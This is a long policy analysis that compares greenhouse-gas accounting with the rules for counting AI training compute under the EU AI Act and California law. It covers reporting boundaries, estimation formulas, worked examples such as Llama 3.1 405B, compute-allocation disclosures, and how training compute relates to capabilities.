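An emissions inventory with gaps can lead a government to cut emissions too little overall and to neglect the sources missing from the inventory. Yona asked an official in British Columbia how accounting methods affected policy on Vancouver Island, where Indigenous groups are campaigning against logging. The official said that with corrected methods "we wouldn't be clear-cutting old growth rainforest." This is one person's judgement about one province, but that person worked for the government that does the accounting.

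In California, the agency that excluded the fires belonged to the government whose progress the inventory measured. This conflict of interest is weaker in the EU because AI developers do not write the counting rules. But at several points the rules leave a developer to judge which computing contributed to its model, and the conflict returns in those cases.

### What the EU counts towards a model

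The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them unless the EU's Court of Justice interprets the law differently. The AI Act gives three examples of computing that counts: pre-training, the main run that builds a model's general abilities from a large body of data; fine-tuning, further training on narrower material; and generating synthetic data, training data that a model produces. The Commission thought a complete list unworkable, so it set a general rule that a developer should count all the compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

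The compute used to generate synthetic data counts unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed the other 90 to make the selection. Publicly accessible synthetic data is excluded because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public material.

A developer that merges models by combining their parameters, or starts a run from existing parameters, must count the compute used to train each original model. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) warned in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research service, that this could discourage a useful technique, because merging two models adds up their compute without adding up their capabilities in proportion.

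The total excludes most compute spent on failed work. The guidelines leave out compute that improves a model only through what humans learn from it, such as exploratory research or a failed experiment in generating data. An abandoned training run also seems to be excluded, provided the developer keeps none of its parameters or data. Rejected samples do count, however, so a developer will often have to decide for itself whether a discarded batch of data consisted of rejected samples or came from a failed experiment.

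Developers may also leave out safety tests and the training of reward models, which score another model's answers while it learns. The exclusion with the largest potential effect is the compute used to train the "teacher" in distillation, a process in which a "student" model learns to imitate a more capable one.

*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, explains how much compute a reporting boundary can leave out. Distillation uses compute to train a teacher model, run it to produce outputs, and train a student model on those outputs. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. The EU guidelines exclude the teacher's training but do not mention running the teacher, which the general rule would seem to include.

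Lawyers have read the distillation rule in different ways. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) states that a distilled version takes on the compute of the original. The guidelines partly support this reading, because they treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle and name distillation as a technique that makes it harder to tell one model from another. A small version that a developer distills from its own large model might therefore share the large model's legal duties, even though the small version's compute count omits the large model's training.

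Erben and colleagues proposed a simpler test. A developer would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned Go by playing against itself, shows why they included the second condition. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation.

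Under that test, however, the compute used to generate private synthetic data is left out of the total if another developer could reuse the data, whereas the Commission includes it. The two definitions, written for the same law in the same year, differ on an activity that can use a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data took about 25 percent of the pre-training compute budget for phi-4, though it calls this a relatively extreme case.

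### Later training and firms that modify models

In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the pre-training run. This rule fitted the evidence on scaling laws, and developers would not have to measure again after every fine-tune. It also left out little compute at the time, since pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, according to Epoch AI.

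The Chinese developer DeepSeek then used about 20 percent of its R1 model's training compute for later training that improved the model's reasoning. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, conceded that they probably would not have anticipated such a shift a year earlier.

Both the EU and California count training done after the original run. Under the EU guidelines, a model remains the same model from the start of its large pre-training run, whatever the developer does to it after release. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must still monitor its total compute. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Unlike the EU guidelines, SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so its definition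 is narrower on that point.

Under EU guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For an original model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would have to exceed 8 × 10^24. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For other models it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the EU starts to presume that a model is general-purpose.

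The European Commission chose a fraction because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. A fixed figure would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. The Commission concedes in its guidelines that few modifications may reach a third at present. The guidelines also leave a gap, because three companies could each add 30 percent to a model in turn without any of them becoming its provider, and the original developer would not count their work.

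SB 53 contains no such fraction. It covers a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model. Under a literal reading, two partners that split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally could both fall outside the law.

### One model under several rules

Alder, a hypothetical developer, does its main training run on its own chips, which perform 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and on chips rented from a cloud company, which perform 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Alder also runs another firm's model to generate private training data, which takes 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Some months after release, Alder fine-tunes the model using another 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

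The table compares the totals with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the EU uses now and California would adopt under AB 1. It assumes that AB 1 keeps SB 53's wording on what to count.

| What Alder counts | Total in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, as Heim and Koessler advised | 7.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Main run, reinforcement learning and fine-tune, as in SB 53 | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
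| EU guidelines, at release | 9.7 × 10^24 | No |
| EU guidelines, after the fine-tune | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| EU guidelines, after the fine-tune, if the generated data is public | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| EU guidelines, plus the training of the data-generating model | 4.05 × 10^25 | Yes |

The fine-tune, the smallest of the five pieces, takes the model over the EU's threshold. Alder would then have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it had planned the fine-tune from the beginning, it should have included that compute in its estimate before the main run and notified the Commission then. If an unrelated company had done the fine-tune instead, Alder's total would have stayed at 9.7 × 10^24. The other company would not have become a provider, because it would have used far less than a third of the original compute.

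The EU allows a developer's estimate to be off by up to 30 percent, which is more than most of the differences in the table. The final row assumes that the model that generated Alder's data took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Including that compute would put Alder at four times the threshold, far more than a 30 percent error could explain.

### Logging everything a company runs

The EU count covers the computing that produced a particular model, whereas verified compute allocation disclosure covers everything a company's chips do. The company's log would therefore include an abandoned run or a safety test that is missing from every model's total.

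In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs verified disclosures of how companies allocate their compute. Otherwise, a company could follow a rule on the computers that outsiders can see and break the rule on others. Auditors would therefore have to confirm both that the company used its visible compute as it claims and that it has no hidden compute. Lifland considers this check more important than publishing the disclosures, and reports only medium confidence in the argument.

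In the log that Dean and Larsen (2026) describe in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, each entry would give the GPU-hours a job used, the chip type, the time and the user. For a research job, the company also records the code and data sets, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs or agents it started. For a model answering questions, the entry gives the model's name, the number of tokens (small pieces of text) and whether the exchange is later used in training. It includes a transcript unless the company has agreed not to retain the data. Entries for monitoring software refer to the work it monitors.

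The company then converts the GPU-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and uses AI classifiers and staff to sort the jobs. The main categories are serving customers, safeguard classifiers (software that checks for misuse), research and development (R&D) that improves capabilities, other R&D, and idle compute. Idle compute includes spares, downtime and new equipment not yet in service.

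In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes 64 percent of the compute and serving customers takes 19 percent. Safeguards and other research take 4 percent each, and 7 percent is idle. The remaining 2 percent is customer work whose results the company later uses in training. Dean and Larsen define this work as part of serving customers, but the shares add up to 100 only if it is counted separately from the 19 percent. They also count it toward capabilities, which brings that total to 66 percent.

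Other choices would change the shares more. Leaving out idle chips raises the capabilities total from 66 to 71 percent. Safety work is 4 percent if it means only non-capabilities research and 8 percent if it includes safeguards. SB 27's three categories, as Data Governance Signal summarises them, do not specify where to count idle chips.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks, twice as often as SB 27's monthly reports. Besides the shares, it would explain the method and the ratios for converting between chips, list the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error rate. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen, so that readers could judge whether it had sorted its work honestly. Dean and Larsen would first add the disclosure to the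 safety framework that SB 53 already requires, then move it to financial filings or a new law with stronger penalties.

### Capabilities research and safety research

Dean and Larsen class any work that improves capabilities at all as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit they cannot give a crisp definition. For example, training a model to follow instructions more closely can both prevent harm and improve the product. The company has to classify the job within weeks, but a researcher who studies why a model fails may not know until the end whether the answer will make the next model safer, more capable or both.

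In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) wanted a definition that companies couldn't avoid by redescribing their projects. They also wanted experts to agree on how to classify an activity even when they disagree about how much it advances AI.

Classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet both requirements. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition, because a cap on all work would leave companies no protected compute for safety research. Such a cap would also restrict outside access to models, which they value because it spreads power and information. They would still count doubtful cases as capabilities work, ignore jobs too small to matter, and drop the exemptions for narrow safety or product work if these proved too hard to judge.

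Their preference makes sense for a cap on capabilities research, where wrongly exempting a project defeats the purpose. But it makes the remaining category a poor measure of safety effort, because a company whose safety research often improves its models would appear to do very little of it. If California used the same line to set a minimum share for risk mitigation, it would push companies towards safety work with no practical benefits. A cap and a minimum may therefore need different definitions, with some projects in neither category.

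Carbon accounting is of little help on this point, because a company reports the gas it burned without having to explain how it used the heat.

### Whether compute can have three scopes

The three scopes of carbon accounting could be adapted to compute. Scope 1 would cover work on chips a developer owns, scope 2 would cover work on chips it rents, and scope 3 would cover the compute that went into other models it used to build its own.

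The division between owned and rented chips suits compute reporting badly, because a developer that rented all its chips would report no scope 1 compute even if it trained the largest model in the world. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute that leading developers use rather than what they own, and notes that some mainly rent. A company that buys electricity does not run the power station, but a developer that rents chips decides what they compute. Renting chips is more like leasing a lorry. Under the *Corporate Standard*'s operational control approach, a firm that operates a leased lorry reports its fuel under scope 1.

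A separate line for rented chips would still be useful. An auditor could compare it with the cloud company's records, and a government could use it to remove duplicates from a national total.

Embodied compute is more like scope 3. Training a teacher model is direct compute for one developer, but every developer whose models learn from the teacher could also include it in a report. If ten firms used the model that generated Alder's data and each counted that model's training, their reports would together include 3 × 10^26 FLOP from a single run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

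Carbon accountants can divide a steelworks' emissions among its customers by the weight of steel each one buys. There is no comparable way to divide a teacher model's training compute, because using the model does not use it up. If ten developers each reported a tenth of that compute, an eleventh developer using the model would lower everyone's figure without changing any of their models. Embodied compute would make more sense on a separate line, outside the total that a threshold applies to. A developer may not know how much compute its teacher models took to train, but it could name them, and a regulator that already holds the figures could look them up.

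The proposed scheme also has no counterpart to the emissions from petrol burned in cars that Ford has sold. If a developer releases a model for anyone to download, none of the three compute scopes would include the compute that other people use to run and fine-tune it on their own chips.

### Definitions that outsiders can check

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier developer and frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether companies can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, and how simple that is to determine. It must also aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

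Revenue and rented computing do well on this criterion because outsiders can check both against existing records. The EU's exclusion for lessons learned by humans does badly because an inspector would have to establish what a research team learned from an experiment. The criterion applies only to the definitions that decide who is covered, so it would not by itself govern the categories in SB 27's monthly reports. However, the line between capabilities and safety research in those reports is harder for an outsider to check than almost anything in a compute count.

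The definitions that are easiest to verify can also leave out computing that matters. In Alder's case, an outsider could ask the cloud company about the rented chips and estimate the rest of the main run from the size of the model and its data. The compute used to generate the private synthetic data puts Alder over the EU's threshold after the fine-tune, but only Alder's own logs would show how much was used, including for the samples Alder threw away.

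## How emissions and training compute are estimated

Once a company has set its reporting boundary, it mostly calculates its emissions or training compute by multiplying a quantity from its records, such as cubic metres of gas or hours of chip use, by factors it has looked up, measured or assumed. The records are usually good, so most of the uncertainty in both kinds of report comes from the factors.

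### A gas boiler

Carbon accountants use one basic formula:

Emissions = activity data × emission factor × global warming potential

Activity data measures how much of an activity took place, such as the amount of fuel burned. The emission factor is the amount of gas released per unit of that activity. A gas's global warming potential is the warming that one tonne of it causes over a set period, normally 100 years, divided by the warming from one tonne of carbon dioxide over the same period.

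Suppose a factory boiler burns a million cubic metres of natural gas in a year. The meter records volume, but the carbon in gas correlates more closely with its energy content, so the accountant first converts volume into energy. At 36 megajoules per cubic metre, the boiler used 36 terajoules. The standard international factor for natural gas is 56.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule, which gives about 2,020 tonnes. Carbon dioxide has a warming potential of 1 by definition, so converting to carbon dioxide equivalent leaves the figure unchanged.

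The flame also produces about 36 kilograms of methane and 3.6 kilograms of nitrous oxide, using default emission factors. With warming potentials of 28 and 265, each gas adds about one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, bringing the total to 2,022 tonnes. A company inventory includes all three gases, but the EU ETS counts only the carbon dioxide from a boiler.

The calculation is reliable because it depends on a meter and properties of the fuel that laboratories have measured many times. It is much less reliable for gas that leaks before it is burned. If 1 percent of the supply leaked after the meter, the accountant would record that gas as about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the leak would release about 7 tonnes of methane, equivalent to about 190 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

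### Accuracy tiers and smokestack instruments

In the EU ETS, the accuracy an operator must achieve depends on how much its site emits. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) sets numbered tiers, each with a maximum permitted uncertainty. For calculated emissions, this limit applies to the quantity of fuel or material used over the reporting period. For continuous monitoring, in which instruments in a smokestack measure the gas directly, it applies to the year's average hourly emissions.

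| Tier | Quantity of fuel burned | Carbon dioxide measured in the stack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.5% | ±10% |
| 2 | ±5% | ±7.5% |
| 3 | ±2.5% | ±5% |
| 4 | ±1.5% | ±2.5% |

Sites that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year must normally use the top tier for their main fuels, unless the operator shows that this is technically infeasible or unreasonably expensive. The European Commission sets lower minimum tiers for smaller sites. Sites that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year may take fuel quantities from purchase records and do not have to submit evidence of how uncertain those quantities are.

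The rules are stricter for large sites because the same percentage error means more tonnes there. The estimate for a power station that emits a million tonnes could be off by 15,000 tonnes even at the top tier, while the estimate for a site that emits 20,000 tonnes could be off by only 1,500 at the bottom tier.

Emission factors also have tiers. At the lowest tier, an operator uses an international default. At a higher tier it uses a national value, and at the highest it has a laboratory analyse samples of the fuel it burns.

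The EU's verification rules, in the version on EUR-Lex (2021), do not count errors within the permitted uncertainty as misstatements. A verifier would not fault an operator for a meter that reads 1 percent high if the tier allows 1.5 percent. This is fair to operators, and random errors largely cancel out across many sites, but errors in the same direction add up even if each is within the limit.

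Continuous monitoring works without knowledge of the fuel. Instruments measure the concentration of carbon dioxide in the flue gas and the speed of the gas, and software multiplies the two each hour. This suits a plant that burns mixed waste, whose carbon content changes with every delivery. For a uniform fuel such as natural gas, a good fuel meter can be more accurate, because the flow in a wide stack is hard to measure. The instruments also do not separate the carbon that comes from wood from the carbon that comes from coal. The EU treats the two differently, so a plant that burns both still needs fuel records. The EU accepts both measurement and calculation for carbon dioxide, but it requires operators that measure it to check the result against a calculation.

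### Estimates from spending

A company seldom knows how much fuel its suppliers burned, so it often estimates scope 3 emissions by multiplying the money it spent by the average emissions per euro in the supplier's industry. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) examines this method for companies that buy AI services. A common database gives 0.1181 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per euro for computer services, so a firm that spends €100,000 would report 11.8 tonnes. If the AI provider halved its prices, the firm would report half the emissions for the same work on the same chips.

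Llopis-Garcia proposes estimating emissions from the tokens that providers bill for, rather than from spending. The method multiplies the number of tokens by a factor that covers electricity, hardware manufacturing, data-centre construction and training. Spending-based estimates were 1.7 to 12.3 times as high. They were also the same for every model and region, while token-based estimates varied twelvefold between classes of model and ninefold between regions.

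The size of that gap is uncertain because nobody has tested the token method against metered energy. For a mid-sized model, published estimates of energy use per query were 2.4 to 7.2 times the method's estimate, so the method's figures may be too low. The problem with prices exists whichever estimate is right. It would also affect anyone inferring a developer's compute from its spending, because a discount on chips would look like less computing.

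### Two formulas for training compute

The European Commission describes two approaches in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. The hardware-based approach starts from the chips:

Training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

The first three terms give the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data or for one another, so the developer multiplies this maximum by utilisation, the fraction of peak speed the chips reached. In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues put utilisation at 20 to 60 percent for language models.

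The architecture-based approach starts from the model:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the number of operations each parameter requires when the model trains on one token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Training then works backwards from the error in the prediction, using one multiplication and one addition to calculate how the parameter should change, and another pair to carry the error back to the previous layer. If a developer freezes some parameters, it can skip calculating how they should change, so Erben and colleagues count four operations for each frozen parameter.

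A developer may use either approach, or another, as long as it judges that the true figure is within 30 percent of its reported estimate, which is the margin the EU allows. The European Commission also expects it to document its method, assumptions and uncertainty. Under this margin, a developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold for systemic risk.

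### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Few developers still publish the inputs to these formulas for their largest models, but Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The model card (Meta, 2024), a short summary that accompanies the model, gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, whose peak speed the Commission puts at 989 trillion operations per second.

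Utilisation during the run was 43 percent on 8,192 chips, 41 percent on 16,384 chips, and 38 percent when the model trained on very long texts. The table uses 41 percent unless otherwise noted.

| Method | Calculation | Result in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.79 × 10^25 |
| Architecture, detailed count by Erben and colleagues | Adds the cost of handling long texts | 4.06 × 10^25 |
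| Hardware | 30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.41 | 4.50 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, with a tenth of the time lost | The same × 0.9 | 4.05 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, at 50 percent utilisation | 30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.50 | 5.49 × 10^25 |

The basic hardware result is 19 percent higher than the basic architecture result. Part of the gap comes from attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones in the same text. The six-operation formula omits attention, and the compute it requires per token grows with the length of the text. In a model of Llama's dimensions, attention adds about 4 percent to the compute per token for texts of 8,000 tokens, and about two thirds for texts of 131,000. About 5 percent of Llama's training used the longer texts, so the detailed count is only 7 percent higher than the simple one.

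Lost time probably explains much of the rest. Meta measured utilisation while the training job was running, but chips also accumulate hours when a job has stopped. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* records 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, most of them caused by faulty hardware, and reports that useful training took up more than 90 percent of the elapsed time. If the figure was exactly 90 percent, and the chip-hours include the stoppages, the hardware result falls to 4.05 × 10^25, almost the same as the detailed count. The two figures are this close partly by luck, since less time may have been lost and the chip-hours may include later training that the token count omits.

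The last row uses the 50 percent utilisation that the European Commission assumes in its worked examples. The resulting estimate is 45 percent above the simple architecture result, a larger gap than the 30 percent margin allows. The choice is like the one between using a default emission factor and testing the fuel in a laboratory, except that a chip's utilisation varies much more than the carbon content of natural gas.

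Developers can also use the wrong measure of utilisation. Standard monitoring software shows the share of time a chip is doing any work, which can be close to 100 percent during a run like Meta's. Using that figure in the formula would more than double the result. Some developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which can raise the number of operations from six to eight per parameter per token. The Commission excludes this repeated work, so a utilisation figure that includes it would overstate the total.

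For Llama these differences have no legal effect, because every result is at least about four times the EU threshold. For a training run a quarter of the size, the architecture method would give 9.5 × 10^24 and the hardware method 1.13 × 10^25. These figures are within 30 percent of each other, but only the second would trigger a duty to notify. A developer free to choose its method could report the lower figure without making a false statement.

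### Using both methods

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough detail. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and earlier work had found differences of up to a factor of two. They prefer using both methods and averaging the results. If a regulator can use only one, they recommend the hardware method because it is simple, covers every training technique and reveals less about a model's design.

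The study's main text uses a geometric mean, while its annex uses a harmonic mean, which is always slightly lower when the estimates differ. For Llama, the two means are 4.13 × 10^25 and 4.12 × 10^25. For the run a quarter of the size, either mean would be just over the threshold. Fixing the mean in advance would matter more than which one a regulator chose, because the developer could no longer pick the lower estimate.

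As Erben and colleagues explain, the hardware method measures what the chips did without separating one technique from another, but the European Commission's rules exclude work such as safety tests and failed experiments. A developer that runs excluded work on the same chips needs job records to subtract it. The architecture method can estimate the compute for each stage separately, but an inspector would have to know the size of the model and its data, which many developers keep secret.

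Estimates made before training have another source of error, because developers may change their plans. Meta's early experiments suggested training a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens. That gives an estimate of 3.99 × 10^25 FLOP, about 5 percent more than the count based on what Meta actually trained. This error would be small for a regulator who needs early warning, but larger changes of plan are possible.

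### Sparse models

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning it uses every parameter to process each token. Many newer models are sparse. In the most common sparse design, mixture-of-experts, the model sends each token through only some of its parts. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token.

V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only its active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, and counting all of them gives 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The smaller figure is right, and Erben and colleagues recommend counting only active parameters. The European Commission's formula uses total parameters but applies only to some dense models, so a developer of a sparse model has to adapt it. The hardware method needs no adjustment because chips do no arithmetic for inactive parameters.

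### Low-precision arithmetic

Storing numbers with fewer binary digits, or bits, makes each operation less precise but faster. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The European Commission counts all operations equally, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could report about twice the compute for the same chips and hours. Equal counting is reasonable if 8-bit operations train the model about as well as 16-bit ones, and Erben and colleagues report that precision makes only a marginal difference to capability for the same number of operations.

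Developers can misestimate training compute by multiplying a chip's peak speed at one numerical precision by a utilisation figure calculated for another. For example, a chip performing 600 trillion operations a second might be running at 61 percent of its 16-bit peak, or 30 percent of its 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 30 percent by the 16-bit peak would halve the reported compute. Data sheets add to the risk because they often list a doubled speed that the chip reaches only when it can skip half the parameters.

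Training with extremely short numbers raises a harder problem. For one experimental design with 1-bit parameters, Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual six operations could fall to as little as 0.16. They derive this figure by comparing the energy the operations use, which is hard to reconcile with their advice to count every operation equally. If developers adopt such designs widely, regulators will have to decide whether to count arithmetic steps or something closer to the resources those steps use.

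### Reinforcement learning with long answers

The six-operation formula leaves out part of the compute used in reinforcement learning, which is the compute for generating the answers the model trains on. Generating a token requires only the forward step, which takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six more. If the developer trains on every answer, the total is at least eight operations per parameter for each token.

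Many developers have a model generate several answers and train it on the best one. Suppose it generates ten answers of equal length. Producing all ten takes 20 operations per parameter for each token in the chosen answer, and training on that answer takes six. A developer that estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens would report only 23 percent of the total. This formula also omits the compute used by attention, which increases with answer length.

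The hardware method covers generation, but a developer that applied the main run's utilisation to it would report too much compute. A model writes one token at a time, and its chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory, so they perform fewer operations per second than in the main run. The developer could avoid this error by measuring utilisation separately for each phase. That is difficult if the same chips also serve customers, because Erben and colleagues found that utilisation cannot currently be measured for each process on a shared chip.

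These details mattered little when later training stages used little compute. In one example from the study, teaching a 405-billion-parameter model to prefer better answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in its original training. But reinforcement learning for reasoning can take a substantial share of the total. Erben and colleagues listed how to measure it as an open question in 2025, when only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about such training.

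### Mixed chip fleets

A developer may train one model on several types of chip. The European Commission tells it to average their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. This works if all the chips run for the same time at the same utilisation, but they may not. If half the chips are H100s at 40 percent utilisation and half are A100s at 50 percent, using the average speed and average utilisation overstates total compute by 6 percent. The developer can avoid this error by calculating compute separately for each type and adding the results, using information it would already have.

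### Carbon dioxide equivalents and H100-equivalents

Carbon dioxide equivalents express different greenhouse gases in a common unit, and H100-equivalents do the same for different AI chips. In both cases, revising the conversion factors can change the total even when the gases or chips have not changed.

Methane traps much more heat than carbon dioxide but breaks down within decades, so a tonne of it counts as about 84 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years but 28 over 100 years. Scientists also revise these figures. The US EPA raised methane's factor in its reporting program from 25 to 28 in 2024, so a landfill that released the same amount of methane as before would report 12 percent more emissions. Factors for electricity can change a total even more. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B emitted 8,930 tonnes when calculated from the average emissions of the local grids, and zero when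 calculated from the electricity it contracted to buy.

A reasonable conversion between chips depends on the work they do. Based on peak calculating speed, an A100 counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents. But a chip that generates text often spends more time moving data than calculating, and an A100 moves data about 0.61 times as fast as an H100.

Suppose a developer uses 100,000 H100s for research and 100,000 A100s to serve customers. Research takes 76 percent of its compute if chips are weighted by peak speed, but 62 percent if they are weighted by memory speed. The developer would therefore exceed a 70 percent cap on research under the first measure but not the second. If all its chips were of one type, the choice of measure would not affect the shares.

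Dean and Larsen propose that developers publish their conversion ratios, which would show readers what choice each developer had made. To reverse that choice, readers would also need the GPU-hours for each type of chip in each category. The calculation would be simple, but the breakdown might reveal more about a developer's equipment than it wants rivals to know.

Different gases are easier to compare than different chips. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, publishes standard warming potentials for carbon accounting. These figures depend on the period chosen, but once that is settled, a tonne of methane has the same effect whoever releases it. The relative value of two chips depends on the software and the job. A regulator could set a ratio by rule, but no measurement could establish one that is correct for all work.

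### Estimation rules that would transfer

Setting accuracy tiers by developer size would suit compute reporting because the largest developers have the most chips and the best records. A small developer could use a default utilisation figure, while a large one would have to measure utilisation for each phase of training. For a legal threshold, accuracy matters only for models near the threshold, so the tiers should depend on how close a model is to it rather than on the developer's size.

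Tiers based on how much a developer discloses would work less well. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) used such tiers to estimate the emissions from training 5,227 openly available models at 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000. It cross-checked the best-documented models, used patterns in those to fill gaps in the next group, and relied on rough assumptions for the rest. The method suits researchers who have to work with whatever developers publish, but a regulator that adopted it would make reporting easiest for the developers that kept the worst records. When an operator in the EU ETS has missing data, it must use a deliberately cautious estimate, so poor records tend to raise its bill. A high default for utilisation, such as 60 percent, would likewise give AI developers a reason to measure their actual utilisation.

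The carbon rules are also stricter about small sources. The EU ETS lets operators use simple estimates for minor fuel supplies that together make up less than 2 percent of a site's emissions, subject to a limit in tonnes, but operators must still include them. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out the details of techniques that together use less than 20 percent of training compute, reasoning that the estimates already have an error of about that size. But omissions always lower the total, unlike estimation errors, which can go in either direction. A developer should at least have to add a rough figure for what it leaves out.

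The EU already asks AI developers to document their uncertainty, so that rule has partly transferred from carbon accounting. The EU's 30 percent margin for compute is 20 times the top tier's limit for fuel, although the two are not strictly comparable because the compute margin covers a final result and the fuel limit covers a single input. The looser margin suits a threshold but not a cap on research compute, where a few percentage points could decide whether a developer complied. Regulators should concentrate on the least certain input. If a developer knows its chip-hours to within 1 percent and utilisation to within 10 percent, better records of chip-hours would barely improve the compute estimate.

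Fixed factors should transfer most easily. A regulator could publish the peak speed of each chip at each precision, along with a single list of H100-equivalent ratios, and update both on a scheduled date. This would stop developers from choosing whichever ratio made their shares look best. The list would be short compared with the thousands of emission factors carbon accountants use, though new chips would require frequent additions.

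When those factors change, earlier reports are no longer comparable with later ones. The GHG Protocol therefore requires companies to recalculate emissions for their base year, the year against which they measure progress, after a significant change in method or company structure. An AI developer could do the same for past compute shares if it kept the original GPU-hours by chip type. But regulators should not use the recalculated figures to reassess past compliance. Otherwise, a developer that stayed within a cap under the ratios in force at the time could face a penalty because a regulator later decided to count an A100 as more compute.

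## Whether training compute stands for what a model can do

An accurate count of training operations is useful to a regulator only if it predicts something about the model. The same number of operations yields a more capable model each year because researchers keep finding better ways to use them, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has a fixed effect on the climate.

### What scaling laws predict

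In a simple form, scaling laws express a model's prediction error, called loss, as:

Loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and E is the error that no amount of training removes. Researchers fit the constants A and α to results from real training runs. If α is 0.15, multiplying compute by ten cuts the removable part of the error by about 29 percent.

The constants A and α describe one way of building models. A better method changes one or both, so the same C gives a lower loss. Training compute therefore predicts loss well among models built in similar ways at about the same time, but badly between models built years apart.

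Loss is also only loosely related to the abilities that worry regulators. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI used smaller models' results to predict how models with ten times the compute would score on a set of difficult reasoning tests. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score and about 18 for individual tasks. A law about catastrophic risk deals with particular abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and compute predicts those less accurately than it predicts general competence.

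### A fixed threshold after one, two and three years

Researchers measure progress in methods by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same result. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

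Suppose lawmakers set a threshold at 10^26 FLOP because they are worried about what a model trained with that much compute can do. The table shows how many FLOP a developer would later need to build an equally capable model.

| Years since lawmakers chose the threshold | Gain of 1.8-fold a year | Gain of 2.8-fold a year | Gain of 5.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
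| 1 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 |

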